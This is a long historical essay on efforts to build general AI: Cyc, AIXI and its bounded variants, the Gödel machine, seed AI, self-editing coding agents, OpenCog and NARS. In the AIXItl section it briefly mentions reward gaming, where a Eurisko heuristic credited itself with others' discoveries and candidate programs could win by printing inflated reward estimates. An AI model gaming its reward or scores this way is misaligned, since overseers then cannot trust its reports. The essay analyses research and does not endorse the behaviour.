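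The last reasoner in the queue was a general theorem prover that could in principle handle anything. Lenat writes in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team switched it off around 2013, and Cyc ran slightly faster. When a new application was too slow, the staff asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another specialized reasoner based on the answers. So people were writing much of Cyc's reasoning skill by hand, as well as its facts.

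### Forty years of forecasts

Lenat often compared Cyc to a water pump that needs priming. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to understand ordinary text, and after that it would learn by reading. Lenat (1995) recalled that he had expected the learning by reading to begin in the mid-1990s. He wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started out knowing they had "little chance of success", but saw no alternative.

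Most of what outsiders know about the forecasts and costs comes from Yuxi Liu's long 2025 essay *Cyc*, which pieces them together from papers, talks and press reports.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, for about 150 person-years | The team turned from articles to unstated knowledge |
| 1986 | 250,000 rules and 350 person-years for the whole job | About 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million by 2022 |
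| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for Cyc to learn by reading | People still checked each assertion by hand in 2023 |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and by discovery within ten years | Neither had happened by 2025 |
| 1997–98 | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025, according to press reports | No sign of one by 2025 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | 15 million in 2015; Cycorp withdrew the public version in 2017 |

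Histories of AI often repeat the 1986 figures, which count rules. The later totals count assertions of every kind, so the gap in size is smaller than it looks, but the labour still came to almost six times the estimate.

A 1991 press report was more specific, predicting that once Cyc had about 10 million facts, it would learn more easily by reading than from its staff. Cyc had 15 million assertions by 2015, when Lenat said the pump was 95 per cent primed. It had twice as many a few years later, but the predicted shift to reading did not happen. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to add was in special fields such as finance.

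Priming should also have made each new assertion cheaper. Liu finds that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. Priming might explain some of that drop. But by then Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed in 1995 to continue the project, was working mainly for commercial clients, and a bank's written procedures are easier to formalise than the everyday difference between a fruit and a vegetable. Liu adds that costs fall with practice in most industries, and a sevenfold drop over thirty years is not much for a system that was supposed to start learning on its own.

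### The few tests

Few outsiders ever measured what Cyc could do. The best-known test was Project Halo, run in 2003 by Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Cycorp and two other teams each encoded the same 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, an American exam that can earn secondary-school pupils university credit. Their programs then answered questions the teams had not seen. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three performed about as well as the median human candidate. This was a good result for hand-written knowledge but less good for Lenat's theory, since Cycorp's program did no better than the other two, whose teams had nothing like Cyc's stock of common sense.

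Lenat gave a more favourable figure in 2019, from work with the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors there could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and Cyc turned it into a search of the records. Cycorp had to add about 120,000 assertions, around half a per cent of the total, but 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used in answering were already there. If that is right, a lot of knowledge carried over from earlier work, whereas TacAir-Soar's rules for pilots would have been no use in a hospital. But the figure is Lenat's own, and it doesn't show how well an ordinary database with a few hundred special rules would have worked.

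Cyc did worse at reading. Its team reported in 1994 that its grammar could handle about 75 per cent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of USA Today. In 2006 a system that gathered sentences and translated them into CycL got only about half of them right, so it couldn't be left to add knowledge unsupervised.

Nobody published a systematic evaluation of Cyc as a whole. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour giving AI explicit knowledge, wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved or how much of it dealt with common sense. A year later, Davis wrote that anyone asked what interesting things people had done with Cyc was "largely at a loss for an answer".

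### An obituary and a defence

Liu calls the essay an obituary. Liu judges that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity and may never do so, and that its commercial work appears to have been the kind of data integration that firms such as IBM and Oracle also sell. Former employees posting anonymously online described programmers writing special algorithms late at night to get answers that Lenat believed came from general inference. Liu treats these accounts as unverified, but they fit what Lenat wrote about adding reasoners by hand.

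Liu's best argument concerns language. Lenat had always held that a program can't understand English without a large stock of hand-written common sense. By 2023 Cyc had that stock but still couldn't read English, and Lenat hoped that language models, which have no such stock, would translate English into CycL for it.

He and Marcus describe asking GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The answer looked right at first glance, but it represented the date, not the person, as touching the object. They thought Cyc might be able to repair such drafts more easily than it could translate the English from scratch. They may be right, but this implies that a system trained on text had got further with English than forty years of hand-written knowledge had.

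Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc as a partner for language models. They grant that its knowledge is "often not deep and broad enough" and that ChatGPT converses far better. Cyc would add reliability by checking a language model's claims, showing the source of every step in an argument, and generating billions of commonsense statements for training. They also describe a project in which a statistical program found mutations that went with certain diseases, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each pairing. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. It also predicted slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which the researchers could look for in the patients' records. This is a good use for a program that reasons in explicit steps, but Lenat and Marcus don't say how many of its chains proved correct, and their paper doesn't supply the evaluation that Marcus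 had found missing in 2015.

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. Wolfram, who had built a large store of computable facts himself, saw Lenat's way of encoding knowledge as a classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. Lenat's premise has held up better than his method, since language models contain a great deal of everyday knowledge but acquired it from text rather than from hand-written rules.

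Cyc tested whether people can write down enough knowledge by hand to make a system intelligent. Lenat held that nearly all of a system's power came from the amount it knew, and he mocked the hope of finding "Maxwell's equations of thought", a few laws that would explain thinking as Maxwell's explained electricity and magnetism. Because he never looked for a short general program for intelligence, Cyc doesn't show whether one exists. A capable and stubborn team with steady funding tried for forty years to write enough knowledge by hand and couldn't, which is strong evidence that the approach is impractical. It isn't proof, since Lenat once estimated that a typical person knows 100 million assertions, and Cyc has less than a third of that.

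Cyc was apparently large enough. If a typical assertion combines five terms, each from a vocabulary of about a million (20 bits), then its 30 million assertions take up about 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 375 megabytes. That is three times what Turing thought a machine would need to pass his test, and writing it took 2,000 of the 3,000 person-years he had allowed. Much of it concerns special fields, and because many assertions overlap, the shortest program with the same content would be smaller. Turing had recommended the child machine to avoid writing so much by hand.

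In 2025 Vinay Chaudhri and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, called for a successor to Cyc, a new general-purpose store of knowledge that anyone could use and verify. They shared Cyc's ambition but proposed an open framework in which many contributors would follow shared conventions and build modules for practical applications. Language models and robots would draw on the store where their own knowledge falls short. This goal is much easier than Lenat's, because the store can be useful long before it is complete and doesn't have to learn to read.

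## AIXI and seed AI: very short programs

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published something like the "Maxwell's equations of thought" that Lenat had laughed at the hope of finding. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines an agent, AIXI, that starts with no knowledge of any subject. A single formula sets its behaviour in any environment whose rules a computer could follow, so almost everything it knows has to come from experience and computing.

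### One formula for every environment

AIXI acts in turns. On each turn it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over the turns up to some horizon, *m* turns ahead. It doesn't know the rules of its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing what it sees. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the formula, which looks like this when *x* stands for an observation together with its reward *r*:

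```
best a(t) = argmax  Σ     ...   max      Σ     [r(t) + ... + r(t+m)]  Σ  2^(-length(q))
             a(t)  x(t)        a(t+m)  x(t+m)                         q
```

It is easiest to read from the right:

- *q* is any program that, given the agent's actions, prints exactly the observations and rewards received so far, followed by one possible future.
- 2^(−length(*q*)) is the weight of that program. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in the 1960s.
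- The bracket adds up the rewards in that future.
- Each Σ to the left of the bracket adds up over everything the environment might send back, and each "max" assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
- "argmax" picks the action for this turn that gives the highest weighted total.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons and has pressed the left one three times, receiving a reward each time. A 50-bit program in which the left button always gives a reward fits this experience. So does a 60-bit program in which the left button gives a reward the first three times and then only the right one does. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so if these were the only two programs, AIXI would press left again. If no reward came, the shorter program would no longer fit, and AIXI would press right.

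This method needs little experience to learn. Veness and colleagues prove a limit on its total prediction error, which is the sum, over the agent's whole life, of the squared differences between the probability AIXI gives each possible next observation and reward and the true probability. The expected total is at most *K* × ln 2, where *K* is the description length of the environment's rules. For rules that take 1,000 bits, the expected total stays below 694 however long the agent runs.

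Good prediction doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. The weight AIXI gives each environment depends on program length, which in turn depends on the programming language, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a perverse choice of weights can ruin the agent. The agent might start with a very high weight on an environment that withholds all reward forever after any departure from some arbitrary routine. It would then never depart from the routine, so it would never discover that the belief was false. The choice of language can therefore affect the agent for its whole life, even though it matters little when measuring program length.

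Nobody can run AIXI as defined. There are infinitely many programs to consider, some of them never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can pick those out. One can write a program whose answers eventually settle on AIXI's choice, but Hutter points out that nobody could ever be sure they had settled.

The theory deliberately ignores computing time, which Hutter illustrates with the RSA cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message using a public number that is the product of two secret primes. A very short program can decrypt it by finding the two primes and reversing the cipher. AIXI would need to learn only that program, so in Hutter's terms the problem is easy, even though an ordinary computer would take far longer than anyone could wait to factor numbers of the size people use.

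### What the bounded version costs

Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXI weighs programs for the environment, whereas AIXI*tl* compares programs for the agent, and only those of at most *l* bits that choose an action within *t* steps of computing. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out the procedure:

1. Generate every possible proof up to a chosen length. Keep the programs for which one of these proofs shows that the program never overstates the reward it can expect.
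2. Throw out any program longer than *l* bits.
3. On each turn, run all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps. Each gives an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

AIXI*tl* requires the proofs because any program could otherwise win every turn by printing a huge estimate, as one of Eurisko's heuristics scored well by crediting itself with the others' discoveries. Hutter proves that, by this measure, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a proof short enough to find. But the computing time per turn grows as *t* × 2^*l*. The table is based on a million steps per program and a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers.

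| Longest program allowed | Programs to run on each turn | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (5 bytes) | 1.1 × 10¹² | About a second |
| 100 bits (12.5 bytes) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years |
| 1,000 bits (125 bytes) | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸¹ years |

A hundred bits hold about twelve letters of text. The universe is about 14 billion years old. If the program had to be as long as the human genome, at 6 billion bits, the number of candidate programs would have about 1.8 billion digits. These figures exclude the initial search for proofs, which takes even longer because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

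The code for AIXI*tl*, however, grows only with the logarithm of the limits, because it has to contain the limits as numbers and little else. Raising *l* from 100 to 1,000 adds about three bits to the code, plus a few more for a higher limit on proofs, but multiplies the running time by about 10²⁷¹.

Hutter wrote that he had "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions", and admitted that these were highly complicated. Block's lookup table reduces conversation to storage in the same sense. The reduction is still useful as a definition. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax rule in games, which defines perfect chess although no computer can work it out. Hutter also accepted that a practical system should probably start with many special-purpose methods. He gave the example of a robot whose battery runs flat before it can learn about batteries.

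His deeper worry was that evolution did an enormous amount of computing and may have stored results in our genes that nobody can derive from a simple definition of intelligence in any reasonable time. The genome argument doesn't answer this worry, because it limits only the program's length.

### An agent that learned tic-tac-toe

Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing the two parts that make it impractical to compute, one of which is planning. In their version of Pacman, the agent has four actions and 2¹⁶ possible observations, so looking four moves ahead means considering (4 × 2¹⁶)⁴ = 2⁷² futures, or about 5 × 10²¹, before counting different rewards. Their agent instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures at random, drawing more of them from the actions that have looked best so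 far.

The other is the sum over all programs, which the agent replaces with a sum over prediction suffix trees. These trees predict the next bit of input from the most recent bits of history. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might look further back whenever the last bit was 0. There are 458,330 such trees up to five bits deep. At 32 bits, the shallowest setting in the experiments, their number has about 760 million digits. Context tree weighting can still average over all of them exactly, giving simpler trees more weight, because the trees share their branches. The work grows only in proportion to the depth. Programs in general don't overlap this way, which is why nobody has found a similar shortcut for AIXI itself.

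The researchers tested the agent on nine small problems, giving it only strings of bits and not the rules. In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 point and gives the correct answer 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). Opening one after two answers that agree gains about 6.7, so a good player listens more than once.

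In the rock-paper-scissors game, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, and otherwise plays at random. The best reply is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then switch to paper for one round. This strategy earns one point every four rounds on average, and the agent matched that score.

| Problem | Turns of practice | Search time per turn | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
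| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds | 1.28 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds | 1.12 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds | 0.60 (a win pays 2) |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 (the best possible is 1/18) |

With these resources the agent played at or near the best possible level. Pacman was much harder because the agent could see only what was in its line of sight and had to work out the rest. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

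This was an advance on GPS, which needed a handwritten description of every new task. The same code learned all nine problems from reward alone, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs wherever the researchers compared them, though they adjusted its memory and how far it looked ahead for each problem. But the agent needed half a million turns to learn tic-tac-toe, which most people can pick up in a few games. Veness and colleagues said it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound, because it would need far too much experience.

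Later work has mostly widened the set of models or cut out the search. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes Φ-AIXI-CTW, a 2022 agent, as the best approximation of AIXI up to then. That agent's trees can use logical statements about its history as well as the most recent bits. These statements were fixed at the start, and the 2023 paper extends the agent to take in new knowledge as it runs.

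Another variant, Self-AIXI, avoids exhaustive planning by learning to predict its own actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that it then gradually refines its estimates of each action's value, much as ordinary reinforcement learning (learning from reward) does. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also dropped the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally chooses at random to keep exploring.

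Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes as close as one likes to the best possible behaviour, provided that its set of predictors includes the correct one. This condition is hard to meet because the correct prediction depends on what AIQI itself will do. The guaranteed way to meet it uses a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that no ordinary computer can provide. Kim and Lee also tested a version that computers can run, but their main results describe behaviour in the limit, with no estimate of how long AIQI takes to approach it.

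The survey *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also allows deep neural networks as stand-ins for AIXI's uncomputable parts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, suggest that training a language model on text can be seen as a bounded approximation of this kind, though they acknowledge that the theory hasn't been the main force behind modern AI. The comparison makes sense, since both methods predict what comes next from everything that came before. But training a language model adjusts one large set of numbers and never searches all short programs, so its success is weak evidence that such a search could work.

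### The Gödel machine

AIXI*tl* must run all its candidate programs on every turn, however long it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, wanted a program that could get rid of its own slow parts. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes one, named after the logician Kurt Gödel.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may perform poorly, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms describing its hardware, its code, its rewards and whatever people know about its environment. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would bring more reward than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

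Carrying on unchanged includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better change isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, and that the machine can't get stuck with a change only a little better than the one before.

The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove is useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time before proving many of the provable ones. This didn't trouble Schmidhuber, who thought that people can't do much either when nobody can prove that a change is useful.

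The need for proof is the weakest point in Schmidhuber's case. Engineers constantly improve programs without proofs, by trying changes and keeping those that give better results. Suppose a Gödel machine controlled a household robot, and a new vision program would help it recognise cups. To prove that the program would help, the machine would need axioms from which it could work out what cups look like and how often the robot will meet them. Somebody would have to write those axioms, and Cyc had shown how much work that takes. Schmidhuber allows axioms that assume only that the environment follows some computable rule, but few improvements would be easy to prove from them.

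### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been planning a self-improving program since before his debates with Hanson. In a mailing-list post of November 1999, he defined a "seed AI" as one that understands its source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of such a system, but Yudkowsky, unlike the Gödel machine's design, didn't require a proof for every change.

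In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out the technologies and work needed to reach greater-than-human intelligence. In May 2000 he announced a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

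The seed AI plan needed much more hand-written code than the word "seed" suggests. The first milestones in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) were for the parts of the AI to work separately, and then to produce a single "choreographed" thought together, with people deciding in advance exactly how each part would contribute. Yudkowsky also thought the project needed a new programming language, Flare.

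*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided the mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80 per cent of the effort would go into building general intelligence, 10 per cent into making it improve itself, and 10 per cent into making it "Friendly", meaning it would want good outcomes for people. By that estimate, programmers would have to solve most of AGI before self-improvement could help them.

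In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that the seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed forecasts. The institute produced essays, designs and some work on Flare, but never a working seed AI. According to the website, Yudkowsky later shifted the institute from building AGI to warning about it, and publicly counted forecasts like this one among his errors.

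Safety was probably the main reason for the change. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already treated an AI's goals as something to design, and he later came to think that nobody should build such a system until they knew how to get its goals right. The plan therefore ended before anyone tested whether the design could work. Its forecast was wrong, but because so little of the system existed, this is mainly evidence of how far the builders were from the starting point they had described.

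One later system that Wang lists, AERA, starts from a small amount of code, which its developers also call a seed, and builds models of cause and effect from experience. The developers claim it is the only implemented system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement.

Programs that rewrite their own code have made more measurable progress since 2025. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the demand for proof impractical and relies on tests instead. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent edits its own code, and the system scores each new version on programming problems and archives the versions so that later ones can build on any of them.

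*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this raised the share of problems solved from 20 to 50 per cent on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Another system of this kind went from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of its problems, and a later one reached 78.3 per cent on a set of sixty. The last system used a newer language model, so the three scores don't show how much each system gained by editing itself. Schmidhuber also co-authored a system of this kind, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lists among its predecessors.

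The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the code around its language model but does not change the model's billions of learned parameters. It can improve by trial and error because the model proposes sensible changes, so it has to test only a small number of them. AIXI*tl* has no such guide to which programs are worth trying, so it has to run them all.

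## Webmind, OpenCog and NARS: projects of the AGI community

Hutter's account of AIXI and Schmidhuber's account of the Gödel machine both appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2006 book that gave a research field its name. One of its editors, the mathematician Ben Goertzel, has tried to build a general intelligence through four successive systems: Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and OpenCog Hyperon. Pei Wang, who worked for Goertzel for a while, contributed a chapter on his own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). Goertzel combines many methods in the hope that each will make up for the others' weaknesses, while Wang tries to get every capability from a single logic.

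### Leaving mainstream AI

Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began putting the book together in 2001. In the preface, they complained that their kind of work had no name. They contrasted it with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases, and with pure theory that gave programmers nothing to implement. They wanted to engineer general intelligence soon. The serious estimates they had heard of how long this would take ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

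Goertzel understood why most researchers had settled for narrow AI. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he recalls being amazed as a teenager that a program could beat him at checkers on the feeble computers of the time. Simple algorithms often did things that seem to take general intelligence when people do them, so some researchers suspected that the human mind was itself a collection of narrow tricks. The contributors to the book thought instead that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Wang says many of them regarded AGI as the original AI, with the G added because others had taken over the old name for something else.

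Most mainstream AI researchers didn't share this view, so the AGI researchers set up their own institutions. They held a workshop for about 40 researchers in 2006, began an annual conference in 2008, and started a journal in 2009.

People disagree about who came up with the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, says he coined it. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that he suggested it to Goertzel. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997.

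Wang classes OpenCog as an integrated project, whose designers start with an architecture and then fill it with modules based on various techniques. The difficulty is getting the modules to work together. He classes NARS as a unified project, whose designers start with one technique and extend it, and the difficulty is making that technique versatile enough.

### Webmind

Goertzel thought it absurd to write down by hand all the knowledge a mind needs, as Cyc's staff were doing. He saw a mind as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another, create new agents and organise themselves. His first prototype, in 1994, mostly just used up the computer's memory. He then decided the internet could supply the missing capacity, with each connected computer acting like a neuron or a group of neurons.

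In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) describes his attempt to build this as a business. Webmind got its first money in early 1998, enough for about three months. To bring in more, the company built a program that read the news and predicted financial markets. Goertzel says it predicted well but was nearly impossible to sell, because too many frauds and self-deceivers had claimed to predict markets. Investors kept the company going anyway, and at one point it had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil.

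Webmind's design moved away from self-organisation as the team found that a small collection of agents was not enough and began writing specialised ones for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and motivation. They also tried to have the system learn language by extracting patterns from text, but this worked badly, so they turned to databases of rules written by linguists. Language models later learned language from text alone, using a different kind of learner and vastly more text and computing, so Webmind's original idea of learning from text was better than its results suggested.

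Goertzel thought his team was close to its goal in 1999, shortly before they had to rewrite the core of the system from scratch, and again at the end of 2000. Early in 2001 they finished version 0.5, the first with all the modules working together. It had hundreds of interacting settings and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. Each problem made the other worse, because finding good settings takes many experiments.

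Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001. It blamed an overseas media firm that had cancelled a multimillion-dollar investment while arranging to send the money. Goertzel still called the AI "a wonderful ¾ finished thinking machine", but nobody had yet taught it anything, so he could not measure how much work remained. The plan had been to raise it like a child, letting it learn the meaning of words by moving files about in a simple simulated world, but that part had never worked.

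In the last weeks, one of the Brazilian engineers rewrote the most important parts of the system's thinking in about 5,000 lines of C. The whole system had more than 750,000 lines of Java, most of them for jobs such as communication between machines. The small core fits the idea that a general program could be short. But Goertzel said the team could choose those 5,000 lines only because of its years of earlier work, and since nobody had taught the system, nobody knew whether they were the right ones.

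### Novamente and OpenCog

About a dozen former employees planned a company to sell software for analysing gene and protein data, according to the business plan for Cognitive Bioscience (2001). Goertzel, Pennachin, Wang and others also built a successor to Webmind, the Novamente Cognition Engine. It was used for paid work in data analysis, bioinformatics and the control of animated characters. In 2008 Novamente and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute publicly released parts of the code as OpenCog.

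Webmind consisted of many agents. Novamente and OpenCog store knowledge in one shared graph, the Atomspace, and several processes work on it. The graph consists of nodes, such as "Tom" and "cat", and links between them. Unlike the links in an ordinary graph, these can join any number of nodes and can point to other links. The graph can therefore record that Tom is a cat, and also that Mary doubts that Tom is a cat. It can also contain small programs.

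Three of the processes are central to the design. One is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which draws uncertain conclusions. Suppose that 60 per cent of a school's pupils cycle, that 90 per cent of the town's cyclists own a helmet, and that 15 per cent of everyone else does. PLN can estimate how many of the pupils own one:

P(helmet | pupil) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60

The calculation assumes that pupils who cycle own helmets as often as other cyclists do, and that pupils who don't cycle own them as often as other non-cyclists do. Long chains of reasoning accumulate such assumptions, so PLN also tracks how much evidence supports each estimate.

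MOSES learns programs by a kind of evolution. It scores a population of small programs on a task, varies the best ones, and repeats. It also puts each program into a standard form, so it wastes less time on programs that look different but do the same thing.

OpenCog tries to avoid Lighthill's combinatorial explosion through attention allocation, which determines what the other processes work on. Each item in the graph holds an amount of an artificial currency. Useful items gain more and pass some of it to the items they link to. The processes concentrate on the items with the most currency, and the system eventually forgets those that continue to have little.

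Goertzel's main claim for this design is "cognitive synergy". Goertzel and colleagues say that when the brain gets stuck on a problem, it translates the problem from one kind of memory into another so that a different kind of learning can work on it. For example, a simulated character might have to open an unfamiliar box. MOSES might try thousands of programs without success. PLN could infer that the box resembles a drawer, which opens with a pull, and MOSES could then start from programs that include pulling. PLN could also have too many possible inferences to search, until attention allocation directed it to the few facts about boxes that had recently been useful.

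When Soar gets stuck, it also works on the problem in a new way, but it uses the same rules and the same cycle each time, whereas OpenCog would bring in a different method. The example shows how such help could work, but the help could also fail. Each handover takes computing time, PLN may have no relevant knowledge, and two methods can pass a problem back and forth without solving it. Experiments are needed to find out whether synergy outweighs these drawbacks.

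### The 2011 roadmap

OpenCog's developers published a schedule that ran from 2011 to 2023. They warned that it was uncertain and depended on their design being at least roughly right, and said that more money could speed it up.

| Period | What the developers planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Game characters with "toddler-level" intelligence that could talk in simple English | The project controlled simple characters in virtual worlds and experimented with a small humanoid robot |
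| 2013–14 | A complete, integrated early version of a general mind | The parts did not come together as a general mind |
| 2015–16 | Characters that pick up language and knowledge from people; humanoid robots at work outside the laboratory | OpenCog did not reach this level |
| 2017–18 | An artificial scientist running a small biology laboratory; a household robot; a virtual assistant | None of these appeared as planned |
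| 2019–21 | Human-level AGI | Developers considered rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch |
| 2021–23 | A system improving its own code | Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon, a rebuilt OpenCog, as work in progress |

Goertzel and Yu conceded in *From here to AGI*, another roadmap, that architectures of this kind "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested". The 2011 schedule put the easy steps first and made the later ones depend on them. The artificial scientist and the household robot were supposed to grow out of the toddler, and human-level AGI was supposed to come from merging the specialists into one mind. With the early steps incomplete, the later dates had little support.

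### Hyperon

Goertzel and colleagues say OpenCog was rebuilt mainly because it didn't scale well and was hard to use. Two of the developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a neural network library. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than the neural networks, especially on graphics chips.

Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. Suppose the graph contains these three statements:

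```
(Sam is a frog)
(Tom is a cat)
(Sophia is a robot)
```

A programmer can then ask for anything that matches `($x is a robot)` and have MeTTa put each match into the template `(I know $x the robot)`. The result is `(I know Sophia the robot)`. The query is also part of the graph, so other programs can inspect and rewrite it. In principle, a Hyperon system could improve its own methods this way, as a seed AI would.

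Goertzel once thought that a serious AGI researcher should resist the temptation to invent a programming language, because so many people had found after thirty years that they had spent their careers on the language instead of AGI. He says this time is different because the team already knows which programs it wants to write.

In November 2025, Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET and its partners unveiled a first test version, Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1, at a conference in Lisbon, according to Robotics and Automation News. In a statement from the ASI Alliance, the partnership behind the release, Goertzel said that the framework's graph database, the Atomspace, and its language, MeTTa, were now extremely fast and scalable but that the framework needed more work. That speed would remove the obstacle that stopped OpenCog. But it isn't evidence that the processes running on top of them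 add up to general intelligence, and Alpha 1 was a tool for building generally intelligent systems rather than an example of one.

Goertzel's forecast had also moved. By 2026 he was forecasting AGI in 2029, according to Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. That was at least eight years later than the date on the OpenCog roadmap. He remained sure that language models would not be enough, and said in the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) that serious AGI researchers understood that making them larger would not produce full human-level AGI.

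By then, the term AGI had spread beyond the people who popularised it. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed.

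### NARS: one logic for everything

Wang was Webmind's first paid employee, and the company used many of his ideas. He joined with a half-finished thinking machine of his own, which he continued to develop in academic work.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. This is nearly the opposite of AIXI, which assumes unlimited computing power. NARS has to work with the evidence it has and the time available. It is called "non-axiomatic" because later evidence can overturn any of its beliefs about the world. Wang hopes to get learning, planning and reasoning from the same set of inference rules, whereas OpenCog uses different methods for different jobs.

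Each belief in NARS carries two numbers. If *w* is the total number of relevant observations and *w*⁺ is the number that support the belief, then

*frequency* = *w*⁺ / *w*

*confidence* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

The constant *k* sets how much evidence NARS needs to become confident, and its usual value is 1. If NARS has observed ten swans and eight were white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 8/10 = 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. With 1,000 swans, 800 of them white, the frequency would still be 0.8 but the confidence would be about 0.999, a difference that a single probability of 0.8 would not show.

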